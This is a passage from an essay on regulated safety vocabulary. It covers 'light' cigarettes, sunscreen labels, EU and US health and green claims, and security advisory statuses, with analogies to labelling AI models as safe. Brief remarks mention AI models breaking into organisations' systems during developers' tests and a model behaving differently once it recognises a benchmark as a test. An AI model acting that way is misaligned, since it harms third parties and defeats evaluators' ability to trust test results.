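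Naming an activity instead of a function can create a new misunderstanding, and Khlaaf gives “red teaming” as an example. In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. AI developers use the term for probing a model for harmful outputs, which she thinks “boundary or stress testing” would describe better. A buyer with a security background who reads “red-teamed model” could wrongly conclude that the developer's staff had practised responding to an attack.

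The functions can also conflict. Guide 51 cautions that a measure against one risk may create another that is intolerable. A model that refuses all medical questions will never give bad medical advice, but a user with chest pain may lose time before calling an ambulance. The medical rule of claiming “safe” only together with “effective” would expose this problem, but a developer can only show that a model is effective for a particular intended use. ISO/IEC define intended use by the information that comes with a product or, if there is none, by how people generally use it. If a model is sold as an assistant for almost any task, neither the product information nor general usage narrows the intended use much.

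Khlaaf objects that AI developers treat a system as safe because it meets its requirements. She wants them to narrow its intended use first, and borrows the term “operational design domain” from self-driving cars, where it describes the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. Evidence that a car is safe on a motorway in clear weather doesn't show that it is safe on city streets or in bad weather. Without such a domain, she argues, evaluating the risk of a general model is “intractable” because it has too many possible applications. She notes that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design for particular requirements, rather than vehicles in general, and she wants a separate risk assessment for every intended use of an AI system.

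Under her approach, “safe model” might become “model assessed for summarising hospital letters, with a doctor checking each summary”. A hospital learns far more from the second description, although it still needs the results of the assessment. A hospital with no doctor available to check the summaries can also see that the assessment does not apply to it.

The approach is harder to apply to a chatbot open to the public. Users will ask it for things outside the stated domain, and a developer who follows Guide 51 has to consider any reasonably foreseeable misuse. That brings back many of the applications the domain was supposed to exclude. The breaches of July 2026 raise a different difficulty because they happened during the developers' own tests, before any customer had chosen a use. Testing would have to count as a use with its own risk assessment. Guide 51 already has a similar provision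 for standards that specify test methods. If a test could itself create a risk, for instance to laboratory staff, the standard should include a warning, and this would clearly apply to a benchmark of hacking skill.

Even within a narrow domain, somebody has to decide how much risk is tolerable. Khlaaf considers this especially difficult for AI, because models fail in new and unpredictable ways that engineers cannot quantify as they do for industrial control equipment. Developers design the learning process, but this does not determine what a model learns. Better measurement would help quantify the risk, but it would not settle whose tolerance counts. The organisations whose systems the models broke into in July had never agreed to bear any risk from the tests.

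## “Light” cigarettes and “waterproof” sunscreen

ISO/IEC Guide 51 cannot stop a company from printing “safety helmet” on a box, but US law does ban certain words for two products. Cigarette makers have not been allowed to call a cigarette “light”, “mild” or “low” since June 2010, and a 2011 rule bars sunscreen makers from writing “waterproof”, “sweatproof” or “sunblock”. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and, since 2009, tobacco, is responsible for both bans. Sunscreen makers can instead write “water resistant” with a measured number of minutes. Cigarette makers, who were given no substitute wording, turned to colours.

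### Where “light” got its numbers

Tobacco companies began to promote light cigarettes after the US Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking causes disease. They put small holes in the filter, so that each puff draws in air along with the smoke. A laboratory machine that takes standard puffs then collects less tar and nicotine. The FTC had developed this test method, and until December 2008 its guidance was that printing the results on a pack did not break the law.

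So “light” did have a basis. Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, used it for filters that let in 20–30% air, and “ultra-light” for 45–70%. But people don't smoke like the machine. According to *Misperceptions of "light" cigarettes abound*, which reports national survey data on smokers' beliefs, many smokers make up for the weaker smoke by covering the holes with their fingers, and many inhale more deeply, puff more often or smoke more cigarettes.

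Suppose, with invented figures, that a regular cigarette has no holes in its filter, while 30% of each puff on a light one is air drawn in through such holes. On a smoking machine, the light cigarette delivers 70% as much smoke as the regular one. A smoker whose fingers cover half the holes cuts the air to about 15%. If they also take puffs that are 20% larger, each puff delivers 0.85 × 1.2, or 102% of the smoke the machine draws in a puff from the regular cigarette.

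In 2001 the National Cancer Institute concluded that light cigarettes were no less harmful than others, and that many smokers had switched to them instead of quitting. The word “light” was good evidence of a ventilated filter and a low machine reading, but almost no evidence of lower risk. The browser lock had the same weakness, but in the case of cigarettes, a federal court found in 2006 that the companies had knowingly encouraged smokers to believe that “light” meant less harmful.

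### The ban of 2010 and the colours that followed

Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in June 2009, and its ban on descriptors took effect on 22 June 2010. The Act names “light”, “mild” and “low”, but it also covers similar descriptors and implied claims of lower risk, so on paper Congress had anticipated that companies would switch to other words. A company may use these descriptors or claims only if it first satisfies the FDA that the claim is true and that allowing it would benefit public health.

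Philip Morris prepared its customers anyway by attaching notices to packs of Marlboro Lights that told smokers to “ask for Marlboro in the gold pack” in future, according to Daily Research News Online's *FDA Forces Philip Morris to Hand Over Research Docs* (2010). The FDA demanded the company's research on how consumers reacted to the new packaging, and soon stopped the notices.

Gregory Connolly and Hillel Alpert, of the Harvard School of Public Health, studied what happened after the FDA banned “light” descriptors. Their study is summarised in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco industry appears to have evaded FDA ban on 'light' cigarette descriptors* (2013). They read material Philip Morris had sent to shops, including a brochure marked “not to be shown or distributed to consumers”. They compared the reports that manufacturers had filed with the Massachusetts health department for the Marlboro, Camel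 and Newport brands, which together held nearly 60% of the market. They also analysed national sales figures and a telephone survey of 510 smokers from May and June 2011.

Across the three brands, the number of varieties with “light” or a related word in the name fell from 35 in 2009 to none in 2011, while the number named Blue, Gold or Silver rose from 3 to 33. Connolly and Alpert found no significant change in ventilation among 30 renamed Philip Morris varieties. The table gives the Marlboro names and the range of ventilation reported in Massachusetts filings for each category across all brands.

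| Category | Air let in by the filter, 1998–2013 | Marlboro name before the ban | Name after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium or mild | 17–23% | Marlboro Mild | Marlboro Blue |
| Light | 27–32% | Marlboro Light | Marlboro Gold |
| Ultra-light | 50–60% | Marlboro Ultra-light | Marlboro Silver |

Before the ban, colour names gave smokers little information about strength. Camel Gold and Camel Silver, for example, had almost identical ventilation. After the ban, the colours followed the old categories, so the companies had in effect created their own controlled vocabulary. It varied between makers, with blue meaning “mild” on Marlboro and “light” on Camel.

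A year after the ban, 82% of smokers said that their usual brand was “very easy” to identify and another 10% “somewhat easy”. When interviewers asked for the main colour of the pack, 68% gave the right one, ranging from 52% of ultra-light smokers to 80% of those who smoked regular cigarettes, though some may have had the pack in front of them. The light varieties of the three brands held 34% and 33% of the market in the two quarters before the ban, and 31% and 30% in the two after it. Connolly and Alpert described these sales as unchanged, which slightly overstates their case, since the share fell by about three points.

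The 92% is easy to overinterpret. Smokers of regular cigarettes, whose packs had no word removed, found their brand about as easily as everyone else. A smoker can also recognise a gold pack without believing that its contents are safer, and Connolly and Alpert acknowledged that they had not studied that belief. Their evidence does show that the companies kept selling the same range under a new code, and that customers had little difficulty finding the cigarettes they used to buy.

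### Smoking habits after the ban

Alpert, Carpenter and Connolly (2017) later used government surveys of about 70,000 people a year to test whether the ban changed what people smoked. The share of smokers who chose light, mild or ultra-light cigarettes fell from 61.6% before the ban to 56.4% after it, but it had already been falling. After adjusting for that trend and for smokers' backgrounds, they detected no effect of the ban. They also detected no effect on the market share of low-tar cigarettes.

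Their result for new smokers is less certain. The odds of starting on a light variety were 1.13 times as high after the ban, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.73 to 1.76. The data are compatible with a worthwhile fall of about a quarter in those odds, but also with a rise of about three quarters. Alpert and colleagues also report that the yearly decline in cigarettes smoked per person slowed from 6.8% to 4.3%. They had no comparison population, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the ban's effect.

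The FDA took the view that a renamed cigarette was a new product, which the company could not sell without approval. The manufacturers sued, and in 2016 a federal court decided that only a physical change makes a cigarette new. The court added that the FDA could still require prior approval of label statements to keep them from misleading buyers. The law also gave the FDA power over implied claims, but to use it against a colour, the agency would have to show what the colour implied.

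### Whether smokers believe the colours

*US smokers' beliefs, experiences and perceptions of different cigarette variants* (Yong, Borland and colleagues, 2016) comes closer to measuring that. It uses surveys that had asked American smokers since 2002 whether they agreed with the same statements, such as that light cigarettes are less harmful than regular ones. Agreement fell until about 2005, rose again after 2006 and then levelled off, with no clear change when the ban took effect. In 2013, 12% of smokers still thought their own brand was less harmful than others, or roughly five million people by the researchers' estimate.

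After the ban, smokers of light cigarettes increasingly said that pack colour was a useful guide to taste. By 2013, 45% of them said so, while the figure for smokers of regular cigarettes stayed at around 36%. One smoker, interviewed for *Their Packaging Has Always Been Like a Power*, said of the old words that “now it's just indicated by color”. More encouragingly, the two groups differed less after the ban in how harmful they thought their own brand was, though Yong and colleagues could not tell whether the ban was responsible.

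Experiments on pack colour have had conflicting results. *How does increasingly plainer cigarette packaging influence adult smokers' perceptions* describes an experiment in which Philip Morris gave people identical Marlboro Ultra Lights in red or blue packs. People found the cigarettes from red packs harsher and those from blue packs too mild. *Effects of cigarette package colors and warning labels* (Stone, Mercincavage and colleagues, 2023) reports a longer test with 180 Marlboro smokers. Each received their usual cigarettes in red, gold and plain packs for 15 days at a time, without knowing that the cigarettes never changed. Pack colour did not affect how many they smoked or how harsh or satisfying they found them.

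The smokers in that trial did become less sure of the facts. Before the trial, those assigned packs with text warnings gave wrong or uncertain answers to an average of 1.5 out of eight statements about risk. The average rose to 2.5 with packs in their usual colour and 3.0 with packs in the other colour. Most of the rise was in uncertainty rather than false belief. Because it occurred even with the usual colour, a change of colour cannot be the whole cause. People who receive cigarettes from a laboratory may wonder what is in them. This evidence suggests that gold does not by itself make a cigarette seem mild, and that it may work mainly because smokers have learned what it replaced.

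### Britain and Canada

The European Union banned “light”, “mild” and similar terms from 30 September 2003, and the British government ran a television campaign explaining that all cigarettes are equally dangerous. In *What Happened to Smokers' Beliefs about Light Cigarettes*, Borland, Fong and colleagues compared smokers in Britain with those in the United States, Canada and Australia between 2002 and 2005. In the year after the ban, false beliefs about light cigarettes fell more in Britain than in the other three countries, which is the clearest benefit anyone has found for such a ban.

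By late 2005 false beliefs about light cigarettes had partly returned in Britain, and their overall fall was no larger than in the United States, where “light” was still legal. Borland and colleagues suspect that much of the initial improvement came from the campaign, which ended within a year. But the United States was an imperfect comparison, because well-publicised lawsuits over light cigarettes were under way there and some companies had added their own warnings. Britain improved more than Canada, which also had no ban and where beliefs showed no clear trend. However, Canadians had fewer false beliefs to begin with, and the data cannot separate the effect of the ban from that of the campaign. A later study that included Australia's 2006 ban also found only a short-lived improvement and attributed it largely to publicity.

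British companies had meanwhile renamed Marlboro Lights as Marlboro Gold and Silk Cut Ultra as Silk Cut Smooth. When a 2014 EU directive restricted words such as “smooth”, they renamed brands again. *Cigarette brand diversity and price changes during the implementation of plain packaging* records that Carlton Smooth Blue became Carlton Bright Blue.

In 2006, Canada's three major cigarette manufacturers agreed with the Competition Bureau (2006) to remove “light” and “mild” from 79 brands by the end of July 2007. Regulations published in the Canada Gazette (2011) later banned the words. Canadian rules have since restricted substitutes for them. A guide from the Government of Canada (2025) allows a brand name on a package only if it “does not evoke a colour or a characteristic of a filter”. This rule, evidently written with cigarettes in mind, also applies to chewing tobacco.

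Removing the colours may not be enough to stop smokers believing that some cigarettes are less harmful. In one British experiment, smokers and young people judged a plain white pack less harmful than a branded one, but a plain brown pack at least as harmful, according to *Is Consumer Response to Plain/Standardised Tobacco Packaging Consistent with Framework Convention*. Ventilated cigarettes also still feel smoother on the throat, which many smokers take as a sign that they are less harmful. After South Korea banned the descriptors in 2015, *The importance of the belief that "light" cigarettes are smoother* argued for banning ventilation as well.

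### Minutes in place of “waterproof”

In the United States sunscreen is legally a drug, so the FDA can dictate how it is tested and labelled. The agency first proposed a testing and labelling rule in 1993, and received nearly 2,900 submissions on a later draft. It published *Labeling and Effectiveness Testing; Sunscreen Drug Products for Over-the-Counter Human Use* in June 2011. The FDA banned “waterproof”, “sweatproof” and “sunblock” because these claims “overstate their effectiveness”, as Packaging Digest's *FDA requires changes to sunscreen labels* put it. All three words suggest complete protection, which no sunscreen provides.

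A seller may label sunscreen “water resistant” only after a standard test, and must add either “40 minutes” or “80 minutes”. The time is how long a user can expect the stated SPF to last while swimming or sweating, according to Packaging World's *FDA announces rules to change sunscreen labels*. SPF (sun protection factor) is how many times more ultraviolet light it takes to redden protected skin than bare skin.

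For the 40-minute claim, volunteers wearing the sunscreen move about in fresh water for 20 minutes, rest for 15 without towelling the treated skin, and go back in for another 20. The 80-minute claim requires four 20-minute periods in the water. Technicians then expose the skin to a lamp that imitates sunlight and measure the remaining SPF. The 2011 rule requires results from ten volunteers, half the number in the earlier draft.

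The scale is coarse, perhaps on purpose. A sunscreen that would last 75 minutes gets the same “40” as one that barely passes, and a maker whose product would last three hours cannot advertise that. In return, shoppers have only two times to compare, and companies cannot compete by printing longer ones.

The FDA also requires makers of sunscreens that are not water resistant to tell customers to choose one that is if they plan to swim or sweat, according to National Law Review's *FDA Announces New Rules for OTC Sunscreen Products*. If the FDA had only banned “waterproof”, these makers could have said nothing and let buyers assume the sunscreen was water resistant. Sellers need supporting data and the FDA's approval to claim instant protection, or protection for more than two hours without reapplying.

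Most sellers had until June 2012 to comply and the smallest had another year, though the FDA later postponed both dates. We cannot learn from the rule's text how many labels carry a time that the product would achieve in an independent test, or how many swimmers reapply when that time runs out. Some shoppers probably misread the minutes. A parent could take “80 minutes” as the time a child can safely stay in the sun, when it only describes the sunscreen's water resistance. The test also doesn't cover a swimmer who towels off after half an hour, which is why the label includes an instruction to reapply after towelling.

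Years of surveys recorded what smokers believed and bought, whereas the case for the sunscreen rule rests mostly on its design, which avoids several of the problems that defeated the cigarette ban. It is therefore premature to call the sunscreen rule a success and the cigarette ban a failure.

### Why substitution was easier for cigarettes

Some sunscreens keep their SPF in water for 80 minutes, and the companies that sell them want customers to know it. The rule let those companies keep most of their sales message and took it away from competitors whose products fail the test. Makers of light cigarettes had no comparable true claim, because light cigarettes are no safer than regular ones. The makers could either stop suggesting that some cigarettes are milder on the body or find another way to suggest it.

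Cigarette makers had strong reasons to keep hinting at “light”. Cigarettes that machines measured at 12 milligrams of tar or less made up over half of the US market throughout the years that Alpert and colleagues studied. A sunscreen maker could also profit from hinting at “waterproof”, for instance with a picture of a diver, but it would gain less because it can lawfully print “80 minutes” on the front of the bottle.

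Replacing a word with a measurement does not help if the test measures the wrong thing. “Light” was backed by a tar number for decades, and the number made matters worse. British packs still carried machine readings for tar after the 2003 ban, and Borland and colleagues think these may have continued to lead smokers to believe that some cigarettes were less harmful. The pool test for sunscreen is better because volunteers move about in water roughly as swimmers do, whereas the smoking machine does not cover the filter holes or puff more deeply when the nicotine runs low, as smokers do. A safety score from a benchmark that an AI model can recognise as a test has the same flaw as the tar reading, because the model may behave differently in use.

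The cigarette ban also left the product range unchanged. Each old name had one replacement, so smokers only had to learn that Lights were now Gold, and shop assistants could help them. The sunscreen test sorts products into new groups. Sunscreens that were all labelled “waterproof” may now be labelled 40 minutes, 80 minutes or neither, so a colour code that stood for “waterproof” on all of them would contradict the printed time on some.

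Buyers can also partly check a sunscreen's claim themselves, because someone who burns after an hour in the pool will notice by that evening. With “light” cigarettes, the smoother smoke seems to confirm the claim the label once made, and disease may take decades to appear. The claim was also easier to believe because “light” on food usually suggests a healthier choice.

The companies could attach the old meaning to almost any new sign, so some governments have stopped trying to list the signs they ban. Plain packaging removes most of the places where a sign could go. Uruguay has gone further and limits each cigarette brand to a single variety, a rule that survived Philip Morris's challenge in an international trade dispute. A Marlboro smoker there can't switch to a lighter Marlboro, though one brand can still seem milder than another.

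## Health and environmental claims in the EU and the US

A sunscreen maker may print “80 minutes” once its product has passed a test that the FDA described in advance. Lawmakers have set similar rules for claims that a food is good for health or a product is good for the environment, allowing certain phrases only with specified evidence. The European Union (EU) approves each health claim before any company may use it. In the United States, courts have pushed the FDA to accept weakly supported claims if the company says on the label that the evidence is weak, and researchers have tested whether shoppers understand these statements.

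### The EU's list of permitted health claims

Under the FTC's reasonable-basis rule, a seller needs evidence before making a claim but doesn't need permission. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1924/2006* (2006), on nutrition and health claims for food, is stricter. A company may not claim that a food benefits health until the European Commission, the EU's executive, has authorised the claim and put it on a public list.

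Under the European Union's procedure, a company applies to the responsible authority in one member state, which forwards a valid application to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). EFSA's scientists judge whether the data establish that the food causes the claimed effect. The Commission then decides whether to authorise the claim, and publishes authorised claims with their conditions of use and refused claims with the reasons.

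The European Commission's *EU Register on nutrition and health claims* (2013) includes the exactly worded authorised claim “Barley grain fibre contributes to an increase in faecal bulk”. EFSA published its opinion in 2011 and the Commission authorised the claim in 2012. A company may use it only on food that is high in that fibre, with at least 6 grams per 100 grams or 3 grams per 100 kilocalories. A white loaf with only a little added barley doesn't qualify.

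In 2011 the European Commission refused to authorise a claim that regularly drinking significant amounts of water can reduce the risk of dehydration, because the claim did not have the required form. David Jukes of the University of Reading quotes the legal definition of a disease-risk claim, under which the food must significantly reduce “a risk factor in the development of a human disease”. The applicants had named dehydration as the disease and loss of water from the tissues as the risk factor. EFSA replied that this water loss is a measure of dehydration itself, so the applicants had not shown that water reduces a separate risk factor. A year later the Commission authorised a different claim, that water helps to maintain normal physical and cognitive functions, provided the seller tells buyers that the benefit requires at least two litres of water a day from all sources.

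By March 2023 the Commission had authorised 14 disease-risk claims and refused 30, according to Jukes. Member states submitted more than 44,000 claims, many of them duplicates, about the body's ordinary functions, such as the one for barley. The first list of these, in 2012, authorised 222. These counts show that the standard is demanding, but not how well EFSA separates true claims from false ones, because nobody knows how many of the refused claims were true.

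The review was slow. The Regulation dates from December 2006, EFSA issued its opinions on the function claims between October 2009 and July 2011, and the list followed in May 2012. In 2010 the Commission suspended work on some 2,000 claims about herbal ingredients, and it had still not decided them a decade later. Companies could keep using many of these claims in the meantime, so the delay left unproven claims in use as well as holding back good ones.

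### “Green” and “eco-friendly” since September 2026

The Commission examined 150 environmental claims in 2020 and judged 53% of them vague, misleading or unfounded. If the 150 were a random sample, the true share could easily be anywhere from 45% to 61%, so the common statement that "over half" of green claims are bad is uncertain, though even 45% would be a serious problem. The Commission also found that 40% of the claims had no supporting evidence. *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier*, a press release from the European Environmental Bureau, a network of campaign groups, reports that almost half of the EU's 230 ecolabels have very weak verification or none.

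The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825*, which has applied since 27 September 2026, restricts generic environmental claims such as “eco-friendly”, “green” and “biodegradable”. Sellers can still make broad claims in two main ways.

The EU ban on generic environmental claims doesn't apply if a company explains the claim clearly and prominently in the same place. For example, “climate-friendly packaging” is generic, but “100 % of energy used to produce this packaging comes from renewable sources” is specific, so it is allowed if it is true. A company can also make a generic claim if it can demonstrate “recognised excellent environmental performance”. A product can qualify through the EU Ecolabel, an officially recognised national ecolabel, or the top grade under another EU law, such as class A for energy use.

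The evidence has to cover the whole claim. A class A appliance may be called “energy efficient”, but a product with the EU Ecolabel may not be called “biodegradable” if the label's criteria for that kind of product don't include biodegradability. A seller also may not use “sustainable” or “responsible” on environmental evidence alone, because those words also cover matters such as working conditions. By the same reasoning, a developer could not call a model “safe” because it had refused every request in a test of weapons questions.

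Some claims are prohibited regardless of the evidence. A company may not call a product “climate neutral” on the basis of paying to reduce emissions elsewhere, even if the reductions are real, since buyers would think the claim described the product itself. It may advertise those payments separately if the advertising isn't misleading. A company that makes a promise about the future, such as carbon neutrality by a certain date, must publish a detailed plan, commit resources to it, and have an independent expert check its progress regularly.

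Companies barred from using a word can use pictures instead, as cigarette makers used colours. The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026) explains that images and colours without words cannot count as generic claims, so the automatic ban does not cover a bottle decorated with green leaves. A national authority can still act against the bottle, but it must show that the design is likely to mislead an average buyer into a decision they would not otherwise make. Brand names are less of a loophole, because “eco” in a name counts as a claim if buyers are likely to connect it with the environment.

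A company that breaks the rules could be fined 4% of the product's revenue in the country concerned, according to *What to know about the EU's updated anti-greenwashing law* (Clancy, 2026). It might also have to withdraw the product or run advertisements admitting what it did. But enforcement depends on national governments, and the European Environmental Bureau complained on 28 September that too many of them were late in writing the Directive into national law. It is too early to say how strictly authorities will apply it.

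Gros (2026), in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing*, reports a different weakness. The EU had planned a two-part system, but only this part survived, which Gros says leaves companies with “no clear way” of proving their claims. This criticism is too harsh for the generic words, because the Directive names the accepted proofs for them. It is fairer for specific claims. Nobody has to check the sentence about renewable energy before it goes on the box, and the Directive doesn't say what records would support it.

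Some companies may stop talking about the environment altogether, which is good if they had no evidence but a loss if they had made a real improvement and found certification too expensive or the explanation too long for a small package, a practical difficulty Clancy describes. The head of the textile certifier OEKO-TEX suggests addressing this with a certificate number and a code that shoppers can scan, though OEKO-TEX has an interest in selling certificates. The Directive has been in use for only about ten weeks, so it is too early to tell whether companies are proving their claims or dropping them.

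### How a US court chose disclaimers

In the United States, the FDA authorises a health claim on food if there is “significant scientific agreement” among qualified experts that the evidence supports it. In the 1990s the agency applied the same standard to dietary supplements. Two supplement sellers, Durk Pearson and Sandy Shaw, asked the FDA to approve four claims. Three linked antioxidant vitamins, fibre and omega-3 fatty acids to a lower risk of cancer or heart disease. The fourth was that 0.8 mg of folic acid in a supplement prevents certain birth defects better than a lower amount in food.

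The FDA refused all four claims. For the first three, it reasoned that researchers had studied foods containing the ingredient, so something else in the food might have produced the benefit. That reasoning was scientifically sound, but the sellers argued that the FDA should have let them print the claims with a note that the evidence was inconclusive.

In *Pearson v. Shalala* (1999), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the FDA's refusal to allow health claims that fell below its standard of evidence. The government had argued that such claims were bound to mislead because they affect shoppers too strongly for them to use their judgement. The judges called this “almost frivolous” and compared it to supposing that people shop under hypnosis. They took more seriously the argument that the claims might mislead because shoppers can't check them, and they accepted that a very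 high standard would prevent confusion. But the First Amendment requires a reasonable fit between a restriction on advertising and its purpose, and the FDA had not considered the much milder remedy of a disclaimer. The court offered examples, including “The FDA does not approve this claim”.

The FDA had predicted that shoppers would be “considerably confused by a multitude of claims” of varying reliability. The court rejected this prediction because the agency had no data. The court doubted that anyone could show that such disclaimers fail, but did not rule it out. It also left the FDA free to ban a claim outright when the evidence against the claim is stronger than the evidence for it.

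The court also ordered the FDA to explain what “significant scientific agreement” meant, a point that matters for any controlled vocabulary. The FDA had never explained the phrase, so companies could not tell how much evidence they needed, and nobody could check whether the FDA was applying it consistently.

Eighteen months after the decision, Harrison (2000) complained in *The Pearson Decision* that no new health claims had followed. In 2001 another court told the FDA to draft “short, succinct, and accurate” disclaimers for one claim. In 2003 the agency set up an interim system with four levels of evidence. By the mid-2000s it permitted nine claims with disclaimers, known as qualified health claims, including three of the four from the lawsuit.

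### What shoppers made of the disclaimers

The FDA and the court had both guessed how shoppers would react. Two FDA researchers then tested this in *Effects of Strength of Science Disclaimers on the Communication Impacts* (Derby and Levy, 2005). They recruited 1,920 shoppers in malls in five regions and showed each one mock labels for two foods. The strongest claims, at level A, carried no disclaimer. For levels B, C and D, some labels described the evidence as “promising but not conclusive”, “limited and not conclusive” or “very limited and preliminary”. Other labels gave the evidence a school grade.

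Disclaimers in words failed to show shoppers how strong the evidence was. Those who read “very limited and preliminary” were about as sure of the science as those who read “promising but not conclusive”, whether the phrase came before or after the claim. Shoppers understood that a B grade was better than a C and a C better than a D, but a B for tuna and a C for eggs made them more certain of the science than the same claim with no disclaimer.

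One explanation is that nobody had told the shoppers that an unqualified claim was the top level. Printing an A on the label might fix that, but Derby and Levy cite a study by an industry-funded group in which the A conveyed more certainty and also led some people to prefer products with lower grades. Derby and Levy think it more likely that shoppers treat the whole label as marketing, and that a mild caveat makes the seller look balanced. If they are right, a developer who adds a modest qualification to “secure” could make readers trust the word more than the evidence warrants.

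The FDA's larger *Experimental Study of Qualified Health Claims* followed in 2007. Each of 7,440 adults in an online panel saw one of 124 labels, so about 60 people saw each label. They rated the evidence from 1 to 5 and rated how likely the product was to reduce the risk of the disease. The table shows how adding a disclaimer to a bare claim changed ratings for foods. Level D has two figures because it covers green tea and two cancers. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

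| Level | Rating of the evidence: words | Rating of the evidence: grade | Rating of the benefit: words | Rating of the benefit: grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | −0.83 | −0.23* | +0.13* | +0.92 |
| C | −1.35 | −1.22 | −0.14* | +0.54 |
| D | −1.60, −2.59 | −2.22, −2.58 | −0.89, −0.98 | −0.29*, −0.47 |

People who saw the C grade rated the evidence more than a point lower than people who saw no grade, so they had understood the grade. Yet they also thought the food more likely to prevent heart disease, perhaps because they took a C as a passing mark for the food. The words did better, but at levels B and C they changed only what people thought of the evidence, not what they expected from the product, and those expectations presumably decide whether people buy it.

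The disclaimers also worked less well on supplements, where the B disclaimer did not significantly lower the rating of the evidence and a B grade raised it by 0.52. The FDA concluded that no scheme consistently helped people distinguish claims that met its highest standard from those one level below.

Words may have worked for foods in 2007, after failing in 2005, because they were blunter, though the two experiments also differed in other ways. The later one tested wording that the FDA had approved for real products, and for green tea and breast cancer the agency had called a benefit “highly unlikely”. But blunt disclaimers can run into legal problems. When the FDA later proposed to state that it “does not agree” that green tea may reduce the risk, a tea company sued, and a court rejected the phrase because it negated the claim. In 2012 the FDA replaced it with wording that refers to “very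 little scientific evidence”. In an experiment, 1,335 Americans aged 55 and over reacted significantly differently to different descriptions of this same evidence. Court rulings may therefore be discouraging the FDA from using the disclaimers that shoppers are most likely to understand.

### Claims that don't name a disease

US companies can avoid most of this by not mentioning a disease. They can instead make a structure/function claim, which describes an effect on the body's structure or workings, such as “calcium builds strong bones”. The claim must be truthful, but it doesn't need FDA approval.

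| Type of claim | Example | FDA's role before sale | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised health claim | “Calcium may reduce the risk of osteoporosis” | Finds significant scientific agreement | None |
| Qualified health claim | “Green tea may reduce the risk of breast or prostate cancer” | Reviews the evidence and the wording | Describes the weakness of the evidence |
| Structure/function claim | “Calcium builds strong bones” | None | Standard text, on supplements |
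| Nutrient content claim | “High in calcium” | Sets the amount required | None |

The standard disclaimer on supplements says that the FDA has not evaluated the claim and that the product is not intended to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent any disease. The wording is the same whether a claim has excellent evidence or almost none, so it can't help a shopper tell which of two supplements has better evidence. It may still correct a shopper's belief that the government has approved both.

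The DSHEA disclaimer on supplement labels may soon become less visible. The rules require it on every panel that carries a claim needing the disclaimer. In December 2025 the FDA announced that it was considering a change, and it expected to drop that requirement, according to National Law Review's *FDA Signals Flexibility on Placement of the DSHEA Disclaimer* (2026). The Council for Responsible Nutrition, the supplement makers' trade association, then petitioned for a rule allowing one boxed disclaimer on a single panel (*CRN Files Citizen Petition Urging FDA to Clarify DSHEA Disclaimer Placement*, 2026).

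Food companies have good reason to choose the lightly regulated phrases. The president of the olive oil company Pompeian told Packaging World that a qualified claim needs “a whole paragraph of disclaimer”, in a type size that depends on the size of the claim's own type. Derby and Levy note that nutrient content claims seem to be more common on labels than authorised health claims, even on products that qualify for both.

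Their experiment also suggests that some companies lose little when health claims are restricted, because shoppers who know what an ingredient does can infer the benefit themselves. Shoppers who read “High in calcium” on orange juice reacted much as they did to the osteoporosis claim, because they already knew what calcium is supposed to do. For less familiar ingredients, the health claim was more persuasive. But shoppers who had first read a one-page summary of the science judged the product's benefits as favourably from a content claim alone as others did from a health claim.

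### Delay, misreading and escape

EU food law requires authorisation even for claims about ordinary bodily functions, so many more claims await review. European shoppers are less likely than Americans to see a claim that no scientist has reviewed, but the counts of approved claims don't show that they understand labels better.

Delaying approval of a true claim can do harm. Before the Pearson case, the FDA first rejected and later approved a simpler claim that folate reduces the risk of neural tube defects, serious defects of the brain and spine. The agency said it had worried about harm to people with anaemia until new studies appeared, while the sellers attributed the approval to political pressure. During the wait, sellers could not put this useful advice for pregnant women on labels. A US appeals court has accepted a review of up to 540 days as reasonable.

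Such waits are easier to justify for an ingredient than for a product that changes often. Barley fibre will have the same effect in ten years. Once the Commission has authorised the claim, any company whose food meets the conditions can use it, so one review covers the whole industry. A claim that an AI model is “secure” applies to one version in one setting. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026, and a 540-day review of the first would have ended long after that version was replaced.

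Directive 2024/825 lets companies make specific claims without waiting for approval, but authorities then have to find the false ones afterwards. US disclaimers also let claims appear sooner, but shoppers have to interpret them, and the FDA's own experiments show that shoppers often misread them. Misreading is the hardest of these problems to notice, because a shopper who mistakes a C grade for a recommendation has no reason to complain, whereas a company knows when it is waiting for approval and a regulator can see an unapproved phrase on a shelf.

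## Status words and severity scores in security advisories

A security advisory is a notice about a flaw in a piece of software. Unlike food disclaimers, which have to work on untrained shoppers with a few seconds to read them, advisories mostly reach specialists. An administrator must decide whether to install an update tonight, wait for the next maintenance day or do nothing. To help with that decision, suppliers can use a short list of fixed words and a scoring system with a published formula.

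Many flaws in a program come from libraries, ready-made code that other people wrote for jobs such as encryption or compression. Scanners compare the libraries in a product with databases of publicly known flaws, most of which have a CVE number. A match shows that the product contains the flawed library, but not that an attacker can reach the flaw, so administrators receive many alerts that don't matter.

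### Four status words

The Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) is a machine-readable format in which a supplier, or anyone else, can state whether a flaw affects a product. A speaker quoted in PortSwigger's *SBOM turns on flashing lights on the dashboard* called it a “negative security advisory” because it can tell customers which alerts to ignore. A working group of experts from companies and public agencies wrote the rules for VEX, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, facilitated the work and published the results. CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023) requires each statement to give one of four statuses, though the document is guidance and not binding policy.

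| Status | Meaning | What the author must add |
|---|---|---|
| Not affected | The flaw does not affect the product, and customers need not act | A reason from a fixed list, or an explanation in free text |
| Affected | The flaw affects the product, and the author recommends action | A statement of what to do |
| Fixed | The product contains a fix | Nothing |
| Under investigation | The author has not reached a conclusion | Nothing, but the status should change later |

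“Not affected” therefore needs a stated reason. “Fixed” is just as reassuring, yet an author can write it without explaining anything.

A VEX statement also specifies much of its own scope. It covers one flaw in named products and must show when the author first issued it and last changed it. The format has no default status, so customers can conclude nothing about a product the supplier doesn't mention. A supplier that hasn't finished checking can honestly write “under investigation”, an option missing for an AI developer who has to choose between writing “secure” and saying nothing.

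### Five reasons for “not affected”

CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022) explains the standard justifications:

- **Component not present.** The product doesn't contain the flawed library.
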